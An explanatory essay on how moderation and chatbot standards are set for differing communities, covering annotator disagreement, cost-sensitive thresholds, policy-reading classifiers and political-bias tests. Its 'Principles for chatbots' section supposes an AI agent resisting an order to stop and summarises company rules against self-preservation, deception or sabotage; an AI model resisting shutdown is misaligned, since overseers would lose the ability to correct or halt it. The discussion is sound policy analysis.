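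The easiest way to give communities separate standards is to use one model and let each community choose its own threshold. A strict forum could hide everything that scores above 0.3, and a relaxed one only what scores above 0.8. The same method works for individuals. Gordon and colleagues cite a finding that raising or lowering a toxicity model's scores by a fixed amount for each annotator made its predictions of individual ratings far more accurate.

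A threshold can capture how strict people are but not differences in what they object to. If one community wants to hide swearing but not jokes about religion, and another wants the opposite, the model must score swearing higher for the first and the jokes higher for the second. No single set of scores can do both, so these communities need separate models or separate rules.

A separate model can also reach a group's usual verdicts without applying the group's standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares language models with the decision policies of organisations, found that in one field, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the policy. These models might therefore give different verdicts on cases outside the test.

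### Chatbots that reflect more than one view

Chatbots can give more than a yes or no, which creates other possibilities. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed three ways for a model to reflect people's differing values. Take the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

- An Overton pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
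- A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that the user specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If half of them want more car-free streets, so does the model in half of its answers.

Distributional models are useful for trying out a survey before paying to run it. They are poorly suited to giving advice, because the user gets one answer drawn at random. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that such a model will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

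The Overton design suits advice better, but someone has to decide which positions are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen range of positions could give weak ones undeserved weight.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several viewpoints. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collected viewpoints from several models trained on different communities and used another model to summarise them.

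Listing more views does not always make an answer better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) suggests measuring both coverage, the share of people's positions that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the listed positions that people actually hold. If people hold four positions and a chatbot lists six, including three that people hold, its coverage is 75 per cent and its validity 50 per cent. The survey covers 70 works published up to October 2026. Only four of them met its criteria for testing the Overton design against people's views, and none did so for a particular country or subgroup.

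A model that matches a population's overall answers can also be badly wrong about the groups in it. If a model predicts that 50 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B will find the forum's comment offensive, it gets the total right, since 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38, but it wrongly predicts that group A is more likely than group B to find the comment offensive.

### Training a chatbot for a country

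Naming a country easily changes a chatbot's answers, but it may not bring them any closer to those of people who live there. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLURAL* by comparing models with measured national values. They took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 training examples. Each example contains a question, an answer that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. They then trained separate copies of a small, older model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

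The researchers compared the results with national profiles from a different survey, whose respondents were managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3 per cent. About 70 per cent of the time, people in India and Japan judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country than the original model's. In Brazil the figure was 58 per cent, which could be due to chance.

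The trained models were still much more alike than the countries, showing only about 18 per cent of the variation between the national profiles. This is compatible with lower errors, because if all five countries differ from the original model in roughly the same direction, moving every copy that way would reduce every error without making the copies distinct. Another training method retained 30 per cent of the variation, so some of the loss came from the method and not the data.

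Part of the difficulty arises earlier, when annotators choose between answers that are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers annotators only secular replies, their choices cannot show this difference.

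Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within each of five countries, using representative samples totalling 15,000 people. The English answers of 21 chatbots fitted the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values 15 per cent of the time. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent, although the request did not mention traditional values. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons and published them.

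*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on ratings from different groups among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on the ratings of liberals and conservatives, of white and Black participants, and of women and men differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on the qualities measured. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity of a model's answers about 53 per cent more than training on majority votes did. Some of this difference may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 rated answers to vote on.

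### Whether demographics predict judgments

All of these group standards assume that knowing someone's group tells a developer something about their judgments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 5,002 of the annotators from the jury learning dataset. They started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator and added layers that people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation shared. For comparison, they also assigned people at random to groups of the same sizes. These are some of the macro-F1 scores for predicting individual labels:

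| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

Real groups did no better than random ones, and none of the differences was significant. The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. Group membership may have been redundant because the models had already learned from each person's own labels, so the test leaves open whether demographics help when a developer knows nothing else about a person.

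In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, covering offensiveness, politeness and three other subjective qualities. When the training data included other labels from the same people, adding their age, gender, race and education slightly improved the model's predictions of their labels. Adding a number that identified each person improved them much more. For people whose labels were not in the training data, demographics barely helped.

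The researchers also found why demographics had seemed useful at first. The improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. There was no consistent improvement for annotators with common combinations.

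This may also explain part of a result from jury learning. A version of the system given only people's groups had an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.61 for the full system. Gordon and colleagues took the drop to 0.81 as a sign that groups carry useful information. But the system used a long list of characteristics for each person, including politics, parenthood and religion, and many combinations may have been rare enough to identify individuals.

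Evidence on whether demographics improve predictions is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. In the 2025 competition, one team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model, while the winning team found that demographics made almost no difference once its model had examples of a person's past answers. The 2023 study used general toxic comments, and its researchers expect group information to help more with posts that mention those groups.

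A developer who wants to know what someone finds offensive should ask them to judge some comments instead of asking for their age and race. This need not take long, since most annotators in the jury learning dataset had labelled only about 20 comments each. It also avoids some sensitive questions, though a record of what a person finds offensive can itself be revealing.

### People who don't fit their group

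A separate standard for group A would not help the 14 people in A who found the comment offensive. Real groups contain many such dissenters. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each of their groups, using a statistic that corrects for chance as kappa does. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on a group's merged ratings would give everyone in the group the same answer, just as the forum's majority label did.

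Dividing people into finer groups helps only while each group has enough people. The form for designing juries offered four genders, seven races and four political affiliations, which makes 112 combinations. The test data contained ratings from 11,262 people, but only 54 were Hispanic conservative men. Even if all 54 rated the same comment and split evenly, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Some moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of traits than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to leave those seats out.

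People also belong to several groups whose standards can conflict. A religious student may belong to one community that objects to blasphemy and another that objects to censoring it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a developer cannot simply add up the answers of overlapping groups, because the same people would count more than once. Clustering people by their answers avoids the overlap because each person is in only one cluster, but the student's cluster may be wrong for a particular subject.

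Personal settings avoid this problem because each person can have their own standard. If people choose their settings directly, nobody has to predict their views from their background. In principle, all 100 people could then see the forum as they wish. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as separate, because a system can predict what one user wants without representing the disagreement among users. The distinction matters for chatbots that answer moral or political questions, because one that always gave users the view they already held would satisfy each of them, but they might never learn that others disagree.

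### Posts that reach several groups

Separate standards work best when one person's setting has no effect on anyone else. If a user dislikes swearing, a forum can hide it from that user without changing what others see. But if someone posts a member's home address, the danger comes from other people reading it. Hiding the post only from that member would not protect her, so the forum needs one decision for everyone.

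Jury learning offers a partial solution for these posts, since the allocation of seats can depend on the subject. In an example by Gordon and colleagues, a news site reserves four of its twelve seats for members of the group that a story concerns, such as women for stories about women's rights. The site still makes one decision, but gives extra weight to people who are more likely to be affected or to understand the issue. Someone must first decide which group a post concerns, and people can disagree about that too. A post about a conflict between two religions concerns both, and the outcome may depend on how many seats each receives.

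### Local standards that harm outsiders

A group's standard can also harm people who did not help set it. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept their survey respondents' values unchanged. If a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, their system produced training examples defending that view. An employer who used the resulting model to screen applicants could turn women away, including women in the same country who reject the view.

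The trained models moved closer to their countries on seven of nine cultural dimensions but hardly changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change. If so, that training restricted how far the model could adapt to local values, and the people of the five countries had not chosen the restriction.

A single standard imposed everywhere would also come from some group and could harm people outside it. Letting standards vary within limits is more promising. Most people would accept that a chatbot may be more formal in Japan than in Brazil, and a developer can allow this while refusing to help any employer reject women. Sorensen and colleagues likewise want models that can adopt many viewpoints "within an acceptable range". But groups also disagree about what that range should be, so collecting judgments from more of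 them will not settle it.

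## Writing the standard down

If groups disagree about which judgments are acceptable, somebody has to set the limits. O'Neil wants people to do this openly, before engineers start work. In her Cato Unbound essay, she asks for a conversation about rules and morals that can include everyone, and wants its conclusions to direct the technical conversation. According to the Python Software Foundation (2017), she compared this to ordinary programming, where a programmer gathers requirements before writing code. Her requirements are decisions about how serious each kind of mistake is. If data scientists make those decisions themselves, they become "de facto policy makers", which she does not want.

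### The cost of each mistake

O'Neil's main example is a group in California that wanted a model to help staff handle calls about children in danger. The agency had too few caseworkers to visit every family. After a needless visit, the state might take a child from a safe home. If staff ignore a real case, the abuse continues. O'Neil asks how many needless visits people would accept to avoid one missed case. Nature described a real project of this kind for a hotline in the Pittsburgh area that receives dozens of calls a day.

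Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, turns an answer to her question into a rule. It has the same form as the rule that might explain why annotators give the benefit of the doubt, but here the agency has to state the costs. If c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed case, caseworkers should visit when *p*, the model's estimate of the probability of real abuse, is high enough that

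p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The harm from each error need not be measured in money, since only the ratio matters. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is again 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Ten calls with a probability of 0.1 will include about one real case and nine needless visits, so the ratio is also the answer to O'Neil's question. An agency that chooses this threshold will visit many families who are probably innocent.

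The consequences of an error can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses 20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 per cent of it when the payment is legitimate. The bank should refuse a 50-dollar payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 23 per cent, and a 1,000-dollar payment if it exceeds about 4 per cent. A child-protection agency could likewise set a lower threshold for babies, who are easier to injure and cannot ask for help.

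A shortage of staff can override the agency's choice of threshold. Suppose it chooses 0.1, and 300 of a month's 1,000 calls score above that, but caseworkers can make only 200 visits. They visit the 200 families with the highest scores, and the lowest of these is a probability of 0.2. The agency is now acting as if a missed case were only four times as bad as a needless visit, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Whoever set the budget has therefore changed the standard, perhaps without knowing it.

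Engineers can also build the ratio into the training data. To make an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if the threshold were 0.1, they would keep only one in nine of the calls that turned out to be harmless. Elkan advises against this for the standard methods he examined, because changing the balance of examples has little effect on them. He recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the threshold afterwards. This also suits O'Neil's purpose, because the agency's decision remains a single number that outsiders can read and staff can change without retraining the model.

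The threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to. O'Neil points out that agencies hold far more information about poor families, and about people who have been homeless or on welfare, so the same behaviour may produce a higher score for them than for a wealthy family with no file. She told the Los Angeles Times that advocates for children might accept inputs that stand in for race and class if those inputs also help to identify children at risk. Parents might well refuse to accept the same inputs.

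### Whose costs to count

A single figure for the cost of a needless visit combines harm to parents, children and caseworkers. O'Neil's ethical matrix keeps these harms apart. She adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. As O'Neil explains in *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, the rows are the groups whom a system affects and the columns are their concerns. A small matrix for the hotline might look like this:

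| | Missed abuse | Needless visit | Unequal treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children | Injury or death | Fear, or removal from a safe home | Less protection if the agency has no file on the family |
| Parents | A partner's or relative's abuse continues | Shame, legal costs, loss of a child | More visits because of old welfare or housing records |
| Caseworkers | Blame when a child dies | Less time for urgent cases | Hostility in neighbourhoods they visit often |
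| Callers | Their warning achieves nothing | A neighbour guesses who called | Less willingness to report if they think the system is biased |

These entries are guesses. In a real audit, O'Neil would invite people from each row to state their own concerns, and would split a row if its members had different ones. They would then go through the cells, asking how much each concern matters to that group, how likely it is to come true and how bad that would be. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) adds that auditors should measure which concerns are coming true before deciding which to deal with first.

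The answers could change how the agency keeps records as well as where it sets the threshold. Parents might say that they mind the visit less than the permanent record of it, which raises their score the next time someone calls. The agency could then delete records of unfounded reports. False alarms would do less harm, which would justify visiting more families.

O'Neil admits that the discussion is subjective and that different participants would lead it differently. The matrix contains no rule for weighing a parent's shame against a child's injury. It also depends on who drew up its rows, and a group that nobody thought of will not be there to object. O'Neil warned in *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast with Kevin Frazier, that nobody can reduce an audit to a checklist and that audits can create a false sense of security, and a neatly completed matrix could easily have that effect.

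### A fairness test in plain words

The last column needs a definition of unequal treatment. *Explainable Fairness* (O'Neil, 2022) starts from the principle that no group should fare better than another on average unless a legitimate characteristic explains the difference. An auditor chooses an outcome, infers each person's group, and measures the outcome for each group. If there is a gap, the company can argue that other characteristics explain it, and the auditor measures again after accounting for those everyone has agreed to allow. The result should be a sentence a non-specialist can understand. O'Neil's example for the Senate forum was that average interest rates on student loans differed by less than one percentage point across race groups, after accounting for borrowers' credit scores.

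A test for the hotline could be: "The share of calls that led to a visit differed by less than 3 percentage points between Black and white families, after accounting for how serious the allegation was." Suppose caseworkers visit 60 per cent of families after a serious allegation and 10 per cent after a minor one, whatever the family's race. If 40 per cent of calls about Black families and 20 per cent of calls about white families allege something serious, the overall rates of visits are

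- Black families: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 per cent
- White families: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent

Accounting for seriousness removes the 10-point gap, so the agency passes. Whether it should pass depends on where the seriousness ratings come from. If callers describe the same bruise in more alarming terms when the family is Black, the agreed explanation hides the bias the test was meant to find.

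In her slides, O'Neil proposes a way to judge such explanations in car insurance. If an insurer wants to use a credit-based score, the auditor calculates the share of the variation in losses relative to premiums that the score explains, and divides it by the share of the variation in the score that race explains. If these shares are 6 and 3 per cent, the ratio is 2. O'Neil leaves the minimum ratio blank, and also asks what should count as a "significant" difference. Colorado's insurance regulator made some choices of this kind in draft rules described in MIT Sloan Management Review. Under those rules, a difference in approval rates mattered if it was statistically significant and exceeded 5 percentage points, though another regulator could reasonably have chosen 2 points or 10.

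Equal rates of visits can also conceal unequal protection, because this test will not detect whether caseworkers miss more real abuse in one group. The agency may learn of a missed case only when the child is hospitalized. O'Neil therefore wants continuing records of both kinds of error and how they are distributed across the population.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A forum has to describe what it forbids, so it can't reduce its rules to a threshold. With a conventional classifier, only the annotators read that description, and the model learns from their labels. If the forum changes its rules, it has to collect new labels and retrain the model.

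In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the user gives the model a policy and a piece of content, and the model outputs a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and tells writers to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and when to pass a case to a person.

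Suppose a forum's policy forbids insults to people because of their religion but allows mockery of beliefs. A member writes, "Anyone who believes in a talking snake is a fool." The model might report a violation and cite the clause on insults. The forum could then add that remarks about believers in general do not count as insults unless they single out a person. If the model follows the new text, it will allow the comment without anyone having to relabel examples.

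OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results, with F1 again balancing missed violations against false alarms:

| Model | Right on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat (requests to a chatbot) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Larger version before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
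| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The figures in the first column look poor because a model gets credit only if it applies every policy in the prompt correctly. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each would be right on all ten only 46 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not report the number of policies, so the column is more useful for comparing models than for judging how often a model would misapply a forum's single policy.

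This process still relies on annotators. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts, and it scores all these models against labels. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It also concedes that reading a policy for every post is slow and expensive, so it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. Costs may fall, since other developers have trained smaller models to read policies. *CoPE* (2025) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters reached an F1 of 91 per cent on its developers' own hate speech data, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-4o.

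### What happens when the text changes

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a policy models were given. They hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models either short definitions of each violation (242 words) or those definitions plus Bluesky's reasons, detailed rules, or both (3,014 words). With only the definitions, models removed far more posts than the human annotators would have. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent.

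This fits poorly with OpenAI's advice that a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, works best for its model. Platforms' real policies are much longer, and Meta's is 26,298 words. The best length probably depends on the model, so a forum should test several versions of its policy on the same posts.

On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 when given the full policy, and Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. The annotators judged that only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so these scores depend on very few cases. Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while Bluesky's system caught about 3 and flagged nothing wrongly. Bluesky may have preferred missing violations to removing harmless posts. F1 does not reflect that preference, but a measure that weighted the two kinds of error by how bad each is would.

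Some models change little when given a new written standard. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to detect its own fixed list of harms. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model from which Meta built it, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training a model on one standard can make it worse at applying others.

Changing a policy's wording can raise a model's score without making the model better at telling reclaimed language from derogatory language. When Chance and Chang added a statement about reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but only because it became more lenient towards both kinds of post. Definitions brought some other models' verdicts closer to the community's but made those of Llama 3 and WildChat worse. They also changed the models' explanations. Words from the definition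 of reclaimed use became prominent even in explanations of why a post was derogatory, so a moderator could easily conclude that a model had applied the definition when it had only repeated its wording.

A forum can also state its standard through past decisions, as courts do with precedents. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini did about as well with example posts (0.59) as with the written policy (0.60), though the examples cost roughly three times as much to process. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares each new post with an editable library of decided cases. A change of policy altered the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in its test set. Editing the library avoids retraining the model, but someone still has to decide how the new policy applies to the old cases.

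### Principles for chatbots

A chatbot needs a broader standard than a moderation tool, because people may ask it anything. OpenAI says its main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about them. It also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Anthropic publishes a constitution setting out how its model Claude should act and why. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

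All three companies have had to decide whether a model should accept being stopped when stopping looks like a mistake. Suppose an AI agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system when an administrator orders it to stop. If it obeys, doctors will be unable to open the files for several hours. Microsoft's draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has forbidden models to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or evading shutdown. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets Claude object but not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training may have given a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

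The agent should stop under any of these texts. Someone who thinks it should put the patients first can find the clause they disagree with, and Anthropic's text also includes an argument for that clause, which they can respond to. Other questions remain open, such as whether this administrator had the authority to give the order, or whether the agent may spend another minute leaving the files in a usable state.

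Publishing a principle does not make a model follow it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models at Anthropic. Some lessons carried over to very different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test, the most obvious method, carried over worst. It improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

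Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some methods carry over to new situations and others don't. Because a good score on familiar dilemmas is weak evidence that a model has absorbed a principle, developers should test it in situations very different from the training examples.

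### Words that need interpreting

OpenAI's guide includes a sample verdict in which the model finds a violation because the content "compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing". Applied as a rule, this reasoning would flag a post in which someone calls the women in her family lionesses, and it would miss one that describes refugees as freight, because that post mentions no animal. Most readers could tell which of these two posts is dehumanizing, but they would have more trouble with a cartoon that draws every nationality as a different breed of dog.

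Developers deal with such words by adding more text. The hate speech policy in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) came from a company's own safety experts, who defined dehumanization and added explanations and borderline examples. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) keeps an official policy fixed, including its ban on content that "dehumanizes" people, and adds a longer playbook for interpreting it, which a system learned from labelled posts. With one such playbook, the model's macro-F1 on new posts was 68 per cent. A learned playbook can make verdicts more consistent with the labels, but it also reintroduces the annotators' standards. New labels could change what "dehumanizes" means in practice without any change to the official policy.

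Models can also interpret the same full policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, along with a post that contained an obscene insult to Christ. Gemma labeled the post intolerance because it attacked Christian belief, and Qwen labeled it rude because of its language. The models agreed on most posts, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Many of the disagreements therefore came from different interpretations of the policy rather than random error.

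Two of the researchers then judged independently which model had made the better decision in each dispute. Their kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the team's annotators on the whole collection. Disputed posts are harder to judge than ordinary ones, and a figure based on only two judges is rough. But both knew the policy unusually well, and studying it more would probably not have led them to agree on whether a crude joke was rude enough to flag.

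Part of the difficulty is that values the policy endorses can conflict. In its guidelines, Bluesky asks users to respect others and also protects certain kinds of expression. A satirical post about a religion may involve both. Policy writers can rank the values in advance, as OpenAI recommends, but any fixed ranking gives bad results in some cases. Always putting respect first would remove most satire from a forum, while always putting expression first would let members insult believers as long as they were joking. Writers usually add exceptions, which also need interpreting.

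### Moderators who share a rulebook

Reddit's volunteer moderators have written rules but still sometimes disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public logs from 24 communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They counted a case as disputed if different moderators took opposite actions on the same item. About one in seven actions belonged to a disputed case.

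That figure overstates how often people disagree, because many of the moderators were simple programs. One removed a comment by a self-described "europoor" because the word was on a list of racist terms. Another enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", which led it to remove a comment containing the word "entrenched". People then restored many such comments. Alipour and colleagues report that 46 per cent of disputed actions were in cases involving a program. They also report that 87 per cent of disputes began with a program and ended with a person, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If the first figure is right, disputes purely among people account for about one action in 14.

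Those disputes were more often about conduct whose meaning depends on intent. Trolling accounted for almost 10 per cent of disputed cases with a recorded reason, and about 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Rules on format, such as a minimum length for comments, caused few disputes. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, been moderators for 51 days longer than that colleague. The researchers take this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It may also reflect seniority, since a newcomer might hesitate to overrule someone who has been there longer.

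The researchers also gave six language models each community's name, description and rules, and asked them to approve or remove individual comments. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases that people had settled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed with each other. Half of the comments in each set were ultimately removed, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The models were small or are now old, and they were given each comment without the surrounding conversation, so a current model with the full thread might do better.

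A low score on disputed cases is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers treated the last moderator's action as correct. They counted a model as wrong when its answer matched the overruled moderator's decision. The communities had also volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere on Reddit.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Alex Feerst doubts that better software can resolve such disputes. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, he writes, "Don't confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem." He asks how automation would help if 50 people can't agree on whether a post breaks a rule, whether the rule is well written, or whether it should exist. Feerst is right that automation can't settle whether a rule should exist, but people who dislike a rule can still agree on what it covers. Detailed guidelines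 produced high agreement among Röttger and colleagues' annotators, who did not have to approve of them. A clearly written rule can therefore reduce arguments about individual posts and leave people freer to argue about the rule itself.

Whoever writes the text still chooses the standard, even if they ask the public for suggestions first. But writing it down lets others see what they chose. When a conventional classifier removes a forum member's joke about religion, she can complain about the result but has no wording to dispute. With a written policy, she can argue that the clause on insults doesn't cover her joke, or that the forum should drop the clause.

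To do that she needs the text the model used. Bluesky publishes its guidelines but not the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to substitute rules from the company whose software does much of Bluesky's automated labelling. She also needs the real reason for the decision, which the model's explanation may not give. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy the model was given. A forum that shows members this reasoning should have a person check it against the policy before rejecting an appeal.

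## Who chooses the standard, and which cases go to people

On most platforms, company employees set the standard, and a forum member who wants a clause removed has to persuade one with the power to remove it. Governments also set standards for the models they buy. Some companies have consulted samples of the public or acted only where opposing groups agree.

### Companies that define even-handedness

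Companies can choose the standard for their chatbots' political answers. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept. Customers who build products on Claude may configure it differently.

To test this, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. A model that defends one side's health policy in three detailed paragraphs and the other's in bullet points gets a low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The comparison was not quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their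 standing instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini did not.

As a check, GPT-5 graded some of the same answers and agreed with Sonnet's verdicts 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. Raw agreement overstates the graders' reliability here, as it did with toxic comments. If two graders each pass 90 per cent of pairs, roughly the average of the six scores, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance, so 92 per cent agreement is a kappa of only about 0.56. The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

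OpenAI built a different test. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger
- giving political opinions as its own
- covering one side when the user had not asked for that
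- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers from the models than angry conservative ones did. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal 1 per cent of the political ones.

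Each company tested models against its own idea of good behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its test checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, which suits disputes about values but not questions where the evidence is lopsided. For example, a model asked to argue for and against a link between vaccines and autism should not give equally strong evidence for both. Anthropic also requires factual accuracy and wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone at the company has to decide which questions lack that consensus.

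### The US government's neutrality order

Both tests appeared within four months of a presidential order on the subject. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies did not know how to comply.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, objectivity and acknowledgment of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.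 A vendor can meet the visibility condition by disclosing its instructions to the model, the model's specifications or its test results. A vendor that breaks the contract and does not fix the breach pays for the model's removal.

The White House budget office turned this into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests and for any changes the vendor made to comply with regulations from a government other than the US federal one, which would include US states. The memo's example of a bias test is the kind of paired-prompt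 test that Anthropic had published a month earlier. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

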